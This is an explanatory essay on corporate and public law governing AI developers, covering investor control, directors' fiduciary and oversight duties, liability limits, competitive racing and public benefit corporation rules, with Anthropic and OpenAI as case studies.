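# Can AI companies be obliged to put safety before their investors' returns?

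## Who controls an AI developer, and when safety costs its investors money

Most companies that build advanced AI have outside investors. They sell access to their models, compete for customers and raise very large sums to pay for computing. Some also say publicly that the technology could cause a catastrophe, and that they will spend money and give up time to prevent one. Whether anyone can hold them to that when it costs their investors money depends on company law, arrangements the companies have written for themselves, and public law.

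This section draws mostly on two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021, makes the Claude models and listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) put its value at around $1.5 trillion and the money raised at more than $107 billion. In its prospectus, the document a company gives potential investors to describe its business and risks, Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

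### Stockholders, directors, officers and the charter

A corporation is a legal person, separate from the people who own it and the people who run it. Stockholders put in money and receive shares. A share normally gives its holder a vote, a claim on profits, and a claim on whatever remains if the company winds up. Stockholders do not owe the company's debts, so if it fails owing more than it has, they lose only what they paid for their shares. Lawyers call this limited liability, and the arithmetic below depends on it.

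Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the board of directors, not the stockholders, manages the business or directs its management, unless the charter provides otherwise. Stockholders elect the directors, and holders of a majority of the voting shares can usually remove any of them with or without cause, though by default they need cause if directors serve staggered terms. The officers (the chief executive and other senior managers) run the company day to day, and in practice the board hires and dismisses the chief executive. So a stockholder who wants a model on sale next month cannot order its release, but can try to replace the directors, who can then replace the chief executive.

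The charter, or certificate of incorporation, is the founding document the company files with the state. It sets the company's purpose, its classes of shares and the rights of each class. It works much like a contract, but only the first investors have a real chance to negotiate it. Open Casebook, a free library of legal teaching texts, explains that later stockholders take their shares on the terms already in place.

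Delaware matters because American courts apply the law of the state of incorporation to disputes among a company, its directors and its stockholders, wherever the company has its offices. Over two-thirds of the Fortune 500 are Delaware companies, according to the Delaware Division of Corporations' *Annual Report Statistics*. Anthropic, which is based in San Francisco, is a Delaware corporation, as is the company through which OpenAI does business. Disputes over their directors' duties go to the Delaware Court of Chancery, where specialist judges decide cases without a jury.

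Delaware also lets a company separate votes from economic ownership. One share carries one vote unless the charter provides otherwise, and under the Delaware Code a class of shares may have full voting powers, limited ones or none. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 151* notes that Google and Facebook gave their founders shares with ten votes each. The dating company Bumble gave each share ten votes if its founder or main financial backer held it, and one vote if anyone else did. A stockholder sued, and in *Colon v. Bumble Inc* (2023) the Delaware Court of Chancery upheld the arrangement, remarking that insiders who issue non-voting stock can keep control "regardless of the level of economic ownership". Financial Express reported that Anthropic's founders own about a tenth of the company and cast 50.1% of the ordinary vote, while a trust with no financial stake elects most of the board. Separating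 votes from ownership can protect directors who want to spend money on safety, but it protects careless directors equally well.

### The levers investors hold

Investors' formal means of control is their vote, which gives them little power wherever founders hold the majority. They can also gain influence through board seats. A charter can give one class of stock the right to elect its own directors, whom only that class can then remove without cause, and large private investors often negotiate for such a seat before investing.

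Investors providing new money have more influence over AI developers than over most companies, because developers commit to computing years before customers pay for it. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) put Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments at about $895.4 billion at the end of September 2026, against revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter. At that pace, the commitments equal some thirteen years of revenue. Whoever finances the gap can attach conditions or decline. But a developer with enough cash can disappoint investors for a while, and Anthropic has a lot of it. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a blogger's close reading of the prospectus, counted about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, before the listing brought in another $107 billion.

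Investors can also sell their shares. If many do, the price falls, so the company gets less for each new share it issues and the savings its staff hold in shares shrink. Once a company is listed, these price changes are visible every trading day. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and closed at $97.17. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reported that the company was worth $1.3 trillion at the close, so the day's fall from the opening price came to roughly $190 billion.

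Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, supply it and resell its products, as Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* pointed out. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025). Even without votes, an investor that is also a supplier has influence over what the company pays and how soon it gets new capacity.

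Employees are the last group with power over a developer, and they take much of their pay in shares. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) expected the listing to create thousands of paper millionaires. Staff with that much at stake may resist a decision that lowers the share price, and a board has to take seriously their threat to leave. In November 2023, OpenAI's board, which owed investors no duty to make a profit, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, venture capitalists and staff who held OpenAI equity pressed for his return, and he was back in five days, as TIME recounted.

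### May it, must it, and can anyone make it?

People arguing about safety duties often confuse three questions. The first is whether a company's directors may spend money on safety without breaching their duties to stockholders. The second is whether the company must spend it. The third is whether anyone can make the company spend it, which depends on whether someone has the legal right to take the matter to a court or regulator and whether the remedy would change what the company does.

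Those with the power to put safety first may have no duty to do so. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME in 2024 that the company's legal form, the public benefit corporation, gives its board "a flexibility, not a mandate", and that he knew of no way for the public to sue over it. On his account, the board may put safety first, but little compels it to. A controlling stockholder can also replace a reckless board without having any duty to do so.

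### Safety that pays for itself

Much safety work needs no legal duty, because customers want it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that businesses prefer models they can understand and control (Semafor, *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO*, 2025). A bank, for example, will pay more for a model that does not leak its clients' data, so a developer that fixes such faults benefits both its investors and the public.

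It is much harder to find a customer who will pay for three extra months of tests on whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Israel told TIME that time in the market with the best model is worth money, while time spent testing a trained model makes its developers surer that releasing it is safe. Anthropic conceded in its prospectus that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals who accept no such limits. Yeni Şafak noted alongside this that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of the latest quarter's revenue, which gives some idea of how much revenue a delay could cost. Anthropic has already faced this conflict between safety and revenue, since it also disclosed that it had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring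 revenues* (2026).

Spending figures do not separate safety work that benefits investors from safety work that costs them money. Anthropic said, in a figure repeated by Hindustan Times, that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July 2026. Some of that work presumably made Claude easier to sell. A "costly safety measure" should therefore mean a safeguard, delay, pause or disclosure that lowers the company's expected value to its investors, even after they count the disasters it spares them.

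### A three-month delay

A little algebra shows why investors choose too few such measures. Suppose a measure costs *c* and lowers the probability of a disaster by *d*. The disaster would do harm *H* to everyone together, investors included. The company is worth *V*. Then:

- society gains from the measure when *d* × *H* is greater than *c*;
- investors gain from it when *d* × *V* is greater than *c*.

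The second line uses *V* instead of *H* because investors have limited liability. Once their shares are worthless, they have nothing more to lose, even if the damage grows.

An imaginary developer has annual revenue of $60 billion and is worth $1.5 trillion, close to Anthropic's figures at its listing. It has a new model ready, but its safety staff ask for three more months of testing and repair, which they expect to lower the chance of a disaster from 3% to 2%. The disaster would do $5 trillion of harm, about a sixth of what the United States produces in a year. The old model keeps selling during the delay, but some customers switch permanently to rivals, and the delay lowers the company's value by $20 billion.

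Society gains 1 per cent of $5 trillion, or $50 billion, for an outlay of $20 billion. Investors would pay $20 billion to save at most 1 per cent of $1.5 trillion, or $15 billion, so they refuse, even if they are fully informed and believe everything the safety staff tell them.

The delay costs 1.33% of the company's value, so investors agree to it only if it lowers the chance of ruin by more than 1.33 percentage points. Society should want it if the reduction is at least 0.4 points. The two therefore disagree only when the reduction is between those figures, as a one-point reduction is. At 1.5 points investors would delay voluntarily, and at 0.3 nobody should delay. Since no one can measure such probabilities to within a point, a board that wants to release will usually be able to find an honest estimate that supports it.

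The rest of the difference between how investors and society weigh harm comes from the gap between *H* and *V*. If the worst possible harm were $1 trillion, and all of it fell on the company, investors would weigh it as society does. Developers should, up to a point, grow more careful as they become more valuable, but the cost of a delay tends to grow too. If that cost stays at 1.33% of the company's value, growth doesn't change whether a delay is worthwhile for investors.

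The $15 billion is also an upper limit, because it assumes that a disaster would make the company's shares worthless. If the shares would lose only 40% of their value, the investors' gain from the delay would be $6 billion.

Finally, the calculation treats investors as caring only about money. They may care about many other things, including staying alive, but share prices will not reflect this. If AI kills everyone, nobody profits from having priced that outcome correctly. thezvi, comparing Anthropic's stock with its bonds, observed that in that case the two "perform identically".

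### Liability beyond the company's means

Making a company pay for the harm it does is not enough if the harm could exceed what the company can pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell examines injurers who are "judgment proof", meaning unable to pay all that a court would award against them. He argues that someone with assets of $30,000 treats an accident that brings liability of $100,000 exactly like one that brings liability of $30,000. His larger example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

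In his model, the right amount of care minimises the cost of care plus the probability of an accident times the full loss. An injurer who cares only about expected cost, and whose assets are smaller than the loss, counts only those assets instead of the full loss and so takes too little care. The second line of the algebra above applies the same idea, with the company's value as the assets. Full liability can therefore raise the investors' gain from the delay to $15 billion, but not to $20 billion.

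The result depends, though, on the kind of liability. Under strict liability, whoever causes harm pays for it, while under a negligence rule they pay only if they took less than due care. Shavell found that negligence gives a stronger incentive to take care, because doing so removes the liability entirely, whereas under strict liability it only makes having to pay less likely. In the imaginary case, a company that releases at once runs a 3% risk of losing $1.5 trillion in court, an expected loss of $45 billion. If the courts regard the delay as due care, waiting costs the company $20 billion but it owes nothing even if disaster strikes, so its investors would choose to wait. However, the courts would have the difficult task of deciding what due care means for a technology whose makers disagree about it. The calculation also assumes that the disaster hurts the company only through lawsuits.

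Shavell found a drawback in each of the other remedies. Compulsory insurance works if the insurer can observe how careful its client is and charge accordingly; if it cannot, full cover leaves the client with no reason to take care. In the imaginary case, full cover would cost about $150 billion without the delay and $100 billion with it. The $50 billion saving would be reason enough to wait, but both premiums exceed the company's annual revenue, so it would probably not release the model at all, even if someone could insure $5 trillion. A minimum-asset requirement shuts out some companies that would have been willing to pay for the expected harm. Lawmakers can also extend liability to those who control the company, threaten managers with criminal penalties, or prescribe the precautions directly, though how well that works depends on what the regulator knows.

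### Investors who own the whole market

The calculation so far assumes that investors own shares only in this company. Many also own shares across the whole market through pension funds and index funds, which changes the result. Suppose that $12 billion of the $20 billion goes to rivals in which the same investor holds shares, so that part costs the investor nothing. Suppose also that $2 trillion of the harm would fall on other listed companies. An investor who owns the whole market then gives up $8 billion but saves one per cent of $3.5 trillion, or $35 billion, and so wants the delay.

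The argument is sound economics, but it describes few of the people who control AI developers. Khaleej Times cited an estimate that index-tracking funds would buy up to 30% of the shares Anthropic offered. The offering was only about 7% of the company, so these funds would own up to about 2% of it. Anthropic's seven founders are far from diversified, with stakes worth nearly $150 billion in a single company. OpenAI is not yet listed, so an ordinary index fund cannot hold both rivals. A broad portfolio also contains many companies that hope to profit from using better AI soon and would lose out if it were delayed. The argument leaves out harm to people who own no shares. Even where diversified investors are numerous, a Delaware court has held that directors owe their duties to stockholders as owners of that particular company, whatever else they own.

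### Competitors who gain from the delay

Competition affects how much safety costs investors more than anything else does. The standard model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report by the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random level of skill between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its safety level is the probability that its AI succeeds. If the AI fails, it causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing. The model also includes a level of enmity, *e*. At 0, a team does not mind who wins, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

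In the simplest version, no team knows any team's skill, including its own. A team that trims its safety slightly improves its chance of coming first, but raises the chance of disaster if it would have won anyway. Teams stop trimming when these two effects balance. With *n* teams, they settle at a safety level of *μ*/(*e* × *n*), or at full safety if the fraction exceeds 1. With *μ* and the enmity *e* both at 1, two teams produce a disaster half the time and five teams produce one 80% of the time. Halving the enmity cuts the risk to 60% for five teams and to zero for two. Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that knowledge increases the risk, which rises from a half to two-thirds if each of two fully hostile teams knows its own skill.

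The percentages mean little in themselves because the model has only one race, one prize and one decision for each team. AI companies sell alongside one another and release new models every few months, and Yeni Şafak noted that none of the leading ones has stayed ahead for long. But thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI, and a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. People who believe that will act as if there were a single prize, even if there isn't one.

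Competition affects both the benefits and the costs of the three-month delay. A rival may release an equally dangerous model during the wait and cancel, say, three-quarters of the reduction in risk. Society's gain would then fall from $50 billion to $12.5 billion. That still exceeds society's cost of $8 billion, because the other $12 billion of the investors' $20 billion cost only moves from one company to another. The investors' gain would fall from $15 billion to $3.75 billion, far below their $20 billion cost.

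If every developer has to wait the same three months, customers can't avoid the delay by switching to a competitor. The delay then costs investors about $8 billion and saves them $15 billion, so they have reason to accept it. Anthropic's position fits this logic. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the company will let in outside evaluators even if other developers don't, but it will slow development only if the rest of the industry does the same.

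## What directors of an ordinary company may do for safety, and what they must do

Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX all build advanced AI as ordinary business corporations, whose directors have no duty to pursue a public benefit. SpaceX took over xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February 2026. xAI began as a benefit corporation, but SpaceX is an ordinary Texas corporation, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a draft prospectus for its stock market listing. Alphabet is a Delaware corporation, and Microsoft is a Washington state one. Meta was a Delaware corporation when a stockholder sued its board in 2022. Most leading rulings come from Delaware, and judges in other states often follow them.

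Directors of an ordinary company owe it and its stockholders two fiduciary duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves properly before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company and its stockholders, not for themselves or anyone else. The imaginary three-month delay tests the duty of loyalty, because it would cost investors $20 billion and save them at most $15 billion, while most of the benefit would go to strangers.

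### Why a court would leave the delay alone

Delaware judges distinguish between what directors ought to do and how closely a court will check that they did it. Laster (2024), in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a Court of Chancery decision, calls these the standard of conduct and the standard of review. The standard of conduct requires directors to try to maximise the company's long-term value for its stockholders. The standard of review for most business decisions is the business judgment rule, under which the court presumes that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. A stockholder who wants closer scrutiny has to show a conflict of interest, gross negligence in gathering information, or bad faith. Otherwise the court upholds any decision that has a rational business purpose, without asking whether it was a good one.

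A delay passes this test easily if the directors hear the safety staff, ask the sales staff what three months would cost, and record why they think waiting serves the company. They might reason that a disaster could destroy the company, that customers might leave after a smaller accident, or that good researchers might resign, and they don't have to be right. Laster adds that a company that becomes a "pariah" by profoundly harming the economy cannot create lasting value for its stockholders, and that directors should take such harm into account.

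Directors also do not have to pursue the quickest profit. In the Airgas case, the Court of Chancery applied a stricter test than the business judgment rule and still let a board block a takeover bid that would have given stockholders an immediate premium, because the directors believed, after a reasonable investigation, that the company was worth more in the long run. By the same reasoning, an AI company's board can delay a new model by three months if it reasonably believes the delay will make the company worth more in the long run.

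However, a costly safety measure by definition lowers the company's expected value to investors. Directors who choose a delay they believe will do this are not trying to maximise value, so strictly speaking they fall short of the standard of conduct. A court will rarely find out, because a plaintiff usually can't prove that the directors didn't honestly expect the delay to pay for itself. The directors' freedom therefore depends on this uncertainty and on what they write down. If the minutes recorded that the board expected the delay to cost stockholders $5 billion and chose it for the sake of humanity, a plaintiff would have the evidence that is usually missing.

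### Dodge, eBay and Revlon

Henry Ford supplied that kind of evidence himself. In 1916 his company had plenty of cash, but he stopped paying special dividends, saying that he wanted to cut the price of cars, build a huge plant and spread the benefits of industry as widely as possible. The Dodge brothers, who owned a tenth of the shares, sued. In *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.* (1919), the Michigan Supreme Court held that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders" and ordered Ford to pay out about $19 million. But it refused to stop the new plant, reasoning that judges are not business experts. Delaying a model is much more like building a plant than like withholding a dividend.

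*eBay v. Newmark* (2010) concerned Craigslist, a website that published most classified advertisements for free. Its founder, Craig Newmark, and its chief executive, Jim Buckmaster, owned most of the shares, and eBay owned 28.4%. After eBay launched a competing site, the two men adopted a "poison pill", a plan that made it prohibitively expensive for anyone to build up a large stake. They said they wanted to protect the company's community-minded culture even after their deaths. The Delaware Court of Chancery struck down the plan, holding that people who choose a for-profit corporation cannot defend such a measure by saying that it keeps the company from maximising its value to stockholders. eBay had not challenged the free advertisements, and Craigslist continued to offer them.

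The strictest limit applies when a board sells the company for cash. In 1985 Pantry Pride bid $56.25 a share for Revlon, the cosmetics company, and announced that it would top any rival. Revlon's directors instead accepted $57.25 from Forstmann Little, on terms meant to end the bidding, partly because Forstmann promised to support the value of notes that Revlon had issued. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors had breached their duty of loyalty. A board may normally look after other groups if stockholders benefit too, but once it has decided to sell, it must get stockholders the best price. So an AI developer's board can decline to sell, but once it has settled on a cash sale, it can't take $90 a share from a buyer who promises to keep the safety team if another buyer offers $100.

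In all three cases, the directors lost disputes about who got the money or who controlled the company. None of the courts overruled a decision about what to make or when to release it.

### The duty to monitor

The business judgment rule protects a board whether it refuses the delay or accepts it. The main exception is the oversight duty, named after Caremark, a healthcare company. Caremark pleaded guilty to a federal crime over payments to doctors and paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements. Its stockholders sued the directors for failing to prevent the payments. In 1996 the Court of Chancery approved a settlement in which the company made modest reforms and the directors paid nothing. The judge, William Allen, thought the claims weak, but he wrote that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings legal problems to their attention.

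A plaintiff can plead a breach by alleging that the directors made no real attempt to set up a reporting system, or that they had one and then failed to monitor it (Mondaq, *Delaware Court Of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support*). Both claims require bad faith, so carelessness isn't enough. Allen called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

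For two decades plaintiffs nearly always lost. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court revived a suit that the trial court had dismissed, over a listeria outbreak in which products made by the ice-cream company Blue Bell killed three people. The complaint alleged that the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time set aside to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to pass on bad reports. Managers had received such reports for years, but the board's minutes did not mention them. The court held that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, and that the managers' own dealings with food inspectors could not replace oversight by the board. The ruling only let the case go ahead, and the parties settled for $60 million, but guides for directors, such as *Board Fiduciary Duty in the AI Era*, sometimes wrongly report that the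 court found the directors liable.

The Boeing case followed the same pattern on a larger scale. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Stockholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that managers reported on safety only when they chose to, and that after the first crash the directors treated it mainly as a publicity problem. In 2021 the Court of Chancery allowed the claims against the directors to proceed. The directors then settled, under terms that had their insurers pay Boeing $237.5 million and required changes to the board and its procedures.

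Those changes mattered after a panel called a door plug blew out of another Boeing aircraft's fuselage over Oregon in January 2024 because workers had not put back its bolts. Stockholders sued again, citing dozens of red flags. Morgan Zurn, the judge who had let the first suit go ahead, dismissed the second in August 2026, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*. The complaint's 95 pages on reports and presentations that the board had received showed that the directors had been paying attention, and how they responded to the risks was a matter of business judgment.

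### A dangerous model that breaks no law

Directors of an AI developer who had no safety committee and never saw the results of tests for dangerous capabilities would look a lot like Blue Bell's directors, if a court accepted that model safety is as central to their business as food safety is to making ice cream. The oversight duty therefore probably requires a developer's board to set up a way of learning about safety problems.

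Now suppose that the system works, and the safety staff report the risk of disaster and ask for their three months. The directors read the report, discuss it for an afternoon and vote to release. If no law forbids the release, they are very unlikely to be found in breach of the oversight duty. In the second Boeing case, the court distinguished business risks, which directors may manage by making informed judgments, from clear legal obligations, which they have no discretion to disobey. After Citigroup lost billions on mortgages, the Court of Chancery had similarly said, in a passage that Laster quotes, that directors need to be able to take risks without a "debilitating fear" of personal liability.

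A plaintiff could argue that red flags about people's safety are different from red flags about money. In January 2026 the Court of Chancery refused to dismiss claims against directors and officers of eXp World Holdings, a property company. According to Mondaq's *Delaware Chancery Court Sends A Clear Message*, the complaint described years of warnings, including an 11-page memorandum, that two of the company's top agents were drugging and assaulting colleagues. The court accepted that this could be "corporate trauma" serious enough for an oversight claim. But in each of these successful claims the directors had allegedly neglected a risk that existing law already covered, since assault is a crime and food and aircraft have to meet legal safety standards. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon may break no law until somebody uses it.

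A safety statute would constrain directors even if its fine were small. Suppose that one required the three months of testing and set a $10 million penalty for skipping it. A company that skipped it would still save $19.99 billion after paying the penalty. But Delaware grants charters only for lawful business, so directors who knowingly break the law for profit are disloyal to the company even if it gains financially. Some scholars have argued that managers may, or even should, break regulatory laws whenever it is profitable, treating the fine as a price, but Laster writes that this view "gets an F in a class on Delaware corporate law". Directors who rely in good faith on a plausible reading of a vague statute, however, are not knowingly breaking it.

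### Harm to stockholders' other investments

The law does not require directors to protect strangers, but an investor who owns shares across the whole market would want the hypothetical delay too. If directors owed their duties to stockholders as owners of whole-market portfolios, the board of a widely held developer might have to delay.

James McRitchie, a Meta stockholder, tried to establish such a duty. *Lawsuit Against Meta Invokes Modern Portfolio Theory To Protect Diversified Shareholders* (Alexander, 2022), written by the head of the campaign group The Shareholder Commons, describes his claim that Meta's directors had ignored how its business affected its stockholders' other holdings. McRitchie cited internal research finding that Instagram made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. He also contrasted the $5 billion the board said Meta had spent on safety with the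 $44 billion Meta spent buying back its own shares in 2021.

The court dismissed the case in April 2024, holding that directors owe duties to stockholders only as investors in that particular company. Laster found support in *Revlon*. Many of the noteholders whom Revlon's board had tried to protect were probably still stockholders, but the directors could not favour them as noteholders. In another case, a company bought back retired employees' shares for $162.46 each, shortly before a sale worth about $700 a share. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors owed the retirees no fiduciary duty when the company bought their shares.

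Loyalty to portfolios would also have "a dark side", in the words of the law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, whom Laster quotes. An investor who owns shares in every company in an industry would gain if those companies stopped competing and all raised their prices.

Although McRitchie lost, a company can still choose his model. Its charter could limit it to businesses that do not profit at the expense of the wider economy, and anything the directors did outside that limit would be void. Whoever controls the company would have to want such a charter, and at Meta that is Mark Zuckerberg. The ruling may also have made some boards nervous. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) calls the result unsurprising but warns that the ruling's broad wording casts doubt on whether directors may choose to reduce the harm their company does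 to others. The warning seems overdone, because directors can nearly always link such a choice to the company's long-term value.

### The case for putting stockholders first

One reason for directors to owe their loyalty to stockholders is that lenders, employees and customers have contracts, while stockholders get only what is left after everyone else has been paid. A second is that a board with a duty to serve everybody can defend almost any decision as good for somebody, so nobody can hold it accountable. A third is that directors have no special right to settle public questions. Kahan and Rock ask why people who cannot agree on a policy as voters should do any better as shareholders. In AI, the question might be how large a risk of catastrophe is acceptable, and a chief executive has no mandate to answer it for everyone else, whether cautiously or recklessly.

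Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, argued for years that the public should expect companies to pursue profit by every legal means, and should therefore pass strong laws against the harm they do. Laster adds that Delaware, a state of about a million people, cannot force anyone to use its law. If it tried to regulate the world's companies through their directors' duties, those that objected would reincorporate in another state.

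One objection is that this division of labour works only if the strong laws exist, and companies can spend their stockholders' money lobbying against them. Strine himself grew more sympathetic to reformers after leaving the bench, writing that the powerful use corporations to weaken the political process. AI makes the problem worse, because developers release new models every few months while legislation can take years, and because damages cannot deter a company from risking far more harm than it could pay for. These are good reasons to distrust profit-seeking under weak laws, but weaker reasons to broaden directors' duties, since a board obliged to weigh everyone's interests could still vote to release a risky model, and the people at risk might still have no way to challenge that decision.

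### Who can sue

When directors breach the oversight duty, they injure the company, so the claim belongs to the company. A stockholder can bring it in a derivative suit, but any money recovered goes to the company. People harmed by a model cannot bring this kind of suit unless they own shares.

A stockholder normally has to ask the board to act before suing. Meta sought dismissal of an oversight suit over human trafficking on its platforms because the plaintiffs had not done so (Fortune, 2024). They replied that asking would have been futile, since the directors would have been deciding whether to sue themselves. To succeed with that argument in Delaware, a plaintiff must show that at least half the board faces a substantial likelihood of liability or lacks independence.

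Since 1986 Delaware has allowed a company's charter to free its directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care, and most large companies have such an exculpation clause. Since 2022 charters can protect senior officers too, though not in derivative suits. No charter can excuse disloyalty, and courts treat bad faith as disloyalty. Mondaq's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* explains that this is how oversight claims can proceed despite the clause. Directors protected by such a clause therefore owe the company no damages if they release a dangerous model through carelessness alone. Because they don't risk paying damages, they also keep the power to decide whether the company should bring such a claim, and they will probably decide against it.

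Most oversight suits also come after a disaster. A stockholder could ask a judge to stop a release, but would need to know what the safety staff had told the board and would have to show, before anything had gone wrong, that the directors were acting in bad faith.

Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026), in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, wrote in May 2026 that no Delaware court had yet ruled on an oversight claim about AI risk. Stockholders have begun to sue over AI all the same:

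- In April, one sued Adobe's directors and officers after copyright owners took the company to court, according to The D&O Diary's *AI-Related IP Litigation Triggers Follow-On D&O Lawsuit* (2026).
- In October, another accused directors and officers of Super Micro, a maker of computer servers, of enabling illegal exports of AI technology to China, as Lotshaw (2026), in *Super Micro Board Sued Over Alleged China Diversions*, reported.
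- In November, Alphabet's board faced a claim that it had ignored warnings about training models unlawfully on creative works, images and voiceprints, according to Eslinger (2026), in *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*.
- In December, a suit in Delaware accused Oracle's board of hiding the risks of its spending on data centres, as Corso (2026), in *Ellison, Oracle Board Accused Of Hiding AI Buildout Risks*, reported.

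These plaintiffs allege that a company broke an existing law or misled its investors. As reported, none of the four suits is about the harm people could do by misusing a model. Given how courts have treated lawful risks, a stockholder's lawyer would have good reason not to include such a claim.

### Founders with the votes, and states competing for companies

Zuckerberg owned 13.6% of Meta at the time of McRitchie's suit but held a majority of its votes. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have together held a narrow majority of the votes for years. Under SpaceX's draft prospectus, Elon Musk would hold about 82.4% of the votes after the listing. National Law Review pointed out that nobody can remove him from his posts without his vote, and that his extra voting power does not expire.

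Directors who owe such a founder their seats may be reluctant to have the company sue him if he ignores his safety staff. Controlling a company does not by itself create a duty to monitor it, and in the eXp case the court rejected a claim that a group of stockholders owed oversight duties on that basis. Zuckerberg and Musk do owe oversight duties, because they are directors and chief executives.

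States have also been competing to protect founders and directors from lawsuits. In March 2025 Delaware made it easier for controlling stockholders to defend their dealings with the company, and exempted them from damages for carelessness. Nevada already held directors liable only for intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law, and in 2025 it narrowed controlling stockholders' duties too. Nevada's statute also expressly lets directors consider society's interests, so a Nevada board has a clearer right than a Delaware board to delay a model for the public's sake.

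Texas went further in May 2025 with SB 29, which gives directors and officers of listed companies protection much like Nevada's. It also lets a company require anyone bringing a derivative suit to hold a minimum stake of up to 3% of its shares. SpaceX, which had moved from Delaware to Texas in 2024, adopted the 3% rule, according to Fortune (2026). Lowndes' *What SpaceX's Record IPO Means for Shareholder Disputes* valued such a stake at roughly $53 billion. A shareholder with that stake must bring any claim for breach of fiduciary duty in the Texas Business Court, or in arbitration if the courts finally rule that the claim doesn't belong there, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX Becomes the First Major IPO Issuer to Implement the SEC's New* (2026).

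Truth on the Market's *SpaceX and the New Geography of Corporate Governance* (2026) describes these changes as a model of disclosure and consent, in which a company states its terms and investors decide whether to buy. That is a reasonable defence of how SpaceX treats its investors. It doesn't address people outside the company, who never agreed to the terms and might have benefited if a stockholder had been able to sue a reckless board. But the terms also protect cautious directors, because a stockholder who wanted to sue them for holding back a profitable model would need the same $53 billion stake.

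## What public benefit corporation law adds

OpenAI and Anthropic both do business through public benefit corporations (PBCs), whose directors must weigh the public's interests alongside the stockholders'. In most other respects, a PBC is an ordinary company. Maryland passed the first PBC law in 2010 and Delaware followed in 2013, according to *AI Governance*, an article by the start-up investment fund Variant. In its briefing *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*, the law firm Weil counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that trade on stock markets or plan to.

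### Eight short sections

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (sections 361 to 368 of the state's corporation law) requires a PBC's charter to name at least one specific public benefit. This can be any positive effect, or reduction of a negative effect, on people or interests other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders. The benefit does not have to be measurable. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, records Anthropic's as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ...". The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* counted 42 uses of the term "Company Purpose" in Anthropic's prospectus, where the company also warned investors that it might not achieve that purpose.

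Section 365 requires the directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit stated in the charter. Directors must therefore consider people whom a model might harm, even if the charter doesn't mention them. But the section doesn't weight or rank the three.

The same section protects directors in several ways. They owe no duty to members of the public because of the stated benefit or any harm the company may do them. They satisfy their duties to the company and its stockholders if their decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in a balancing decision. Without such a conflict, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty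 for the purposes of exculpation, unless the charter says it does. A founder could therefore expose directors to damages for ignoring the public by adding a sentence to the charter.

At least every two years, the company must send its stockholders a statement on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must include the board's objectives, the standards the board adopted to measure progress, facts gathered under those standards, and an assessment of how well the company did. Because the board both sets the objectives and assesses the results, a developer could make it an objective to train all its staff in safety, report that it had done so, and not mention that it had released a model against their advice. The company doesn't have to publish the statement or have an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws require that, though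 a listed company's statement would be hard to keep secret because it goes to all stockholders.

Leaving the PBC form has become easier. Delaware once required a special vote for a company to become a PBC or stop being one. Under the Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019), a company needed approval from the holders of two-thirds of its voting stock to become a PBC. The current code has no special vote for either change, so the usual rule for amending a charter applies. The board proposes the change, and the holders of a majority of the voting shares must approve it.

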